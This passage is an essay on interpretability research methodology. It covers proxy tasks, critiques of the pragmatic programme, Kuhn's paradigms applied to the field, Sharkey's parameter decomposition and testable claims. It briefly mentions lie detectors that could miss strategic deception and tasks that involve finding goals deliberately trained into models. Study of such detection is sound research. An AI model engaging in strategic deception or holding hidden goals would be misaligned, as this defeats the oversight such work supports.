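The proxy task can also be misleading. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it ought to lie, could get a perfect score on a test but still miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how the task might differ from what they care about.

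*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a broader objection, calling the programme "quietly broken". It describes the older approach as a slow bet that understanding networks will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. The history of transfer RNA partly supports this view, because Zamecnik's early work took longer than the two weeks or so of open-ended exploration that Google DeepMind suggests before a researcher looks for a task to validate the findings. But historians remember Zamecnik's bet because it succeeded, and his example doesn't show how many similar bets failed.

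The programme leaves more room for explanation than its title may suggest. Researchers can choose a task that tests understanding, such as discovering a goal that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model, or they can make a prediction that might turn out wrong. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. With tasks defined this broadly, the usefulness test is much the same as Leavitt and Morcos's requirement.

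### Is there a paradigm?

Researchers often excuse vagueness in interpretability by calling the field "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. According to Kuhn, a new field has no paradigm. Once it acquires one, researchers spend most of their time solving puzzles within it, which he called normal science. Results that don't fit, called anomalies, accumulate until the field enters a crisis and researchers debate its basic assumptions. The crisis ends when most of them adopt a new paradigm.

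Olah and Jermyn place interpretability at the beginning of this sequence. Sharkey thinks it has always had a paradigm, inherited from neuroscience, and has already gone through two smaller ones that he calls waves. In the first, researchers studied individual neurons until they ran into polysemanticity. The second began in 2022 with Elhage and colleagues' toy models and relied on sparse autoencoders. Sharkey believes the second wave is now in crisis, and he names the report by Smith and colleagues as the final blow.

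Sharkey puts the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature" at the top of his list of anomalies, and suspects that it causes many of the others. Researchers also can't explain why features are arranged in particular geometries, or say clearly what it means for one representation to span several layers. Olah and Jermyn regard this uncertainty as normal for an early stage of research, but Sharkey thinks a basic concept has stopped working.

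His proposed remedy starts from the network's parameters. In parameter decomposition, researchers write the full list of parameters *θ* as a sum of components:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_k

A proposal Sharkey published in June 2025 defines "feature" by first defining "mechanism". A network's mechanisms would be components that are as simple as possible, with each input needing only a few of them. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not affect answers about anything else. A feature would then be a property of the input that activates one of these mechanisms. Sharkey conceded that the methods for finding such components did not yet work reliably or on a large scale.

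One commenter on Sharkey's post pointed out that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" usually mean that the field has no satisfactory paradigm, which Sharkey doesn't deny. Sharkey also accepts that interpretability may be pre-paradigmatic if it is considered part of machine learning, but he doubts that the question much affects what researchers should do. It may matter a little, because someone who believes the field is in crisis has more reason to look for a replacement for features than to collect more examples of them.

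In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, and more dependent on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws. They consider this natural because meaning is hard to express mathematically. They want a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which would relate to interpretability as physics does to biology. Such a theory could show, for example, whether and when networks represent features as directions.

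Interpretability can be called qualitative even though it publishes many percentages. A figure such as the 76.9 per cent for copy suppression describes one head in one model, whereas Balmer's formula covered a whole series of spectral lines. The equation Aoyama and colleagues found for when induction heads form is closer to the kind of law Simon and colleagues have in mind, and it concerns components that researchers can identify with a fixed test.

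### Provisional names and untestable claims

"Negative name mover" was a good provisional name. Anyone could check whether the heads attended to names and lowered those names' logits, and either claim could have been false. The name did not cover what the heads did on other kinds of text, which gave McDougall and colleagues a definite question to investigate.

Leavitt and Morcos give "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function" as an example of a claim that cannot guide research. No experiment could count against it, because nobody has said what it would mean for these neurons not to be the foundation. Predicting that selective neurons exist is hardly better, since some would probably exist by chance. A better prediction is that ablating these neurons will make the network less accurate.

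The version they call strong compares two possibilities. If the network relies on individual neurons that respond to curves, ablating those neurons should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and ablating the most selective ones should reduce it most. If the network relies more on a direction spread across many neurons, removing that direction should reduce accuracy more. To run these experiments, researchers must specify how they measure a response to curves and what they remove, but they don't need a definition that covers every feature in every network.
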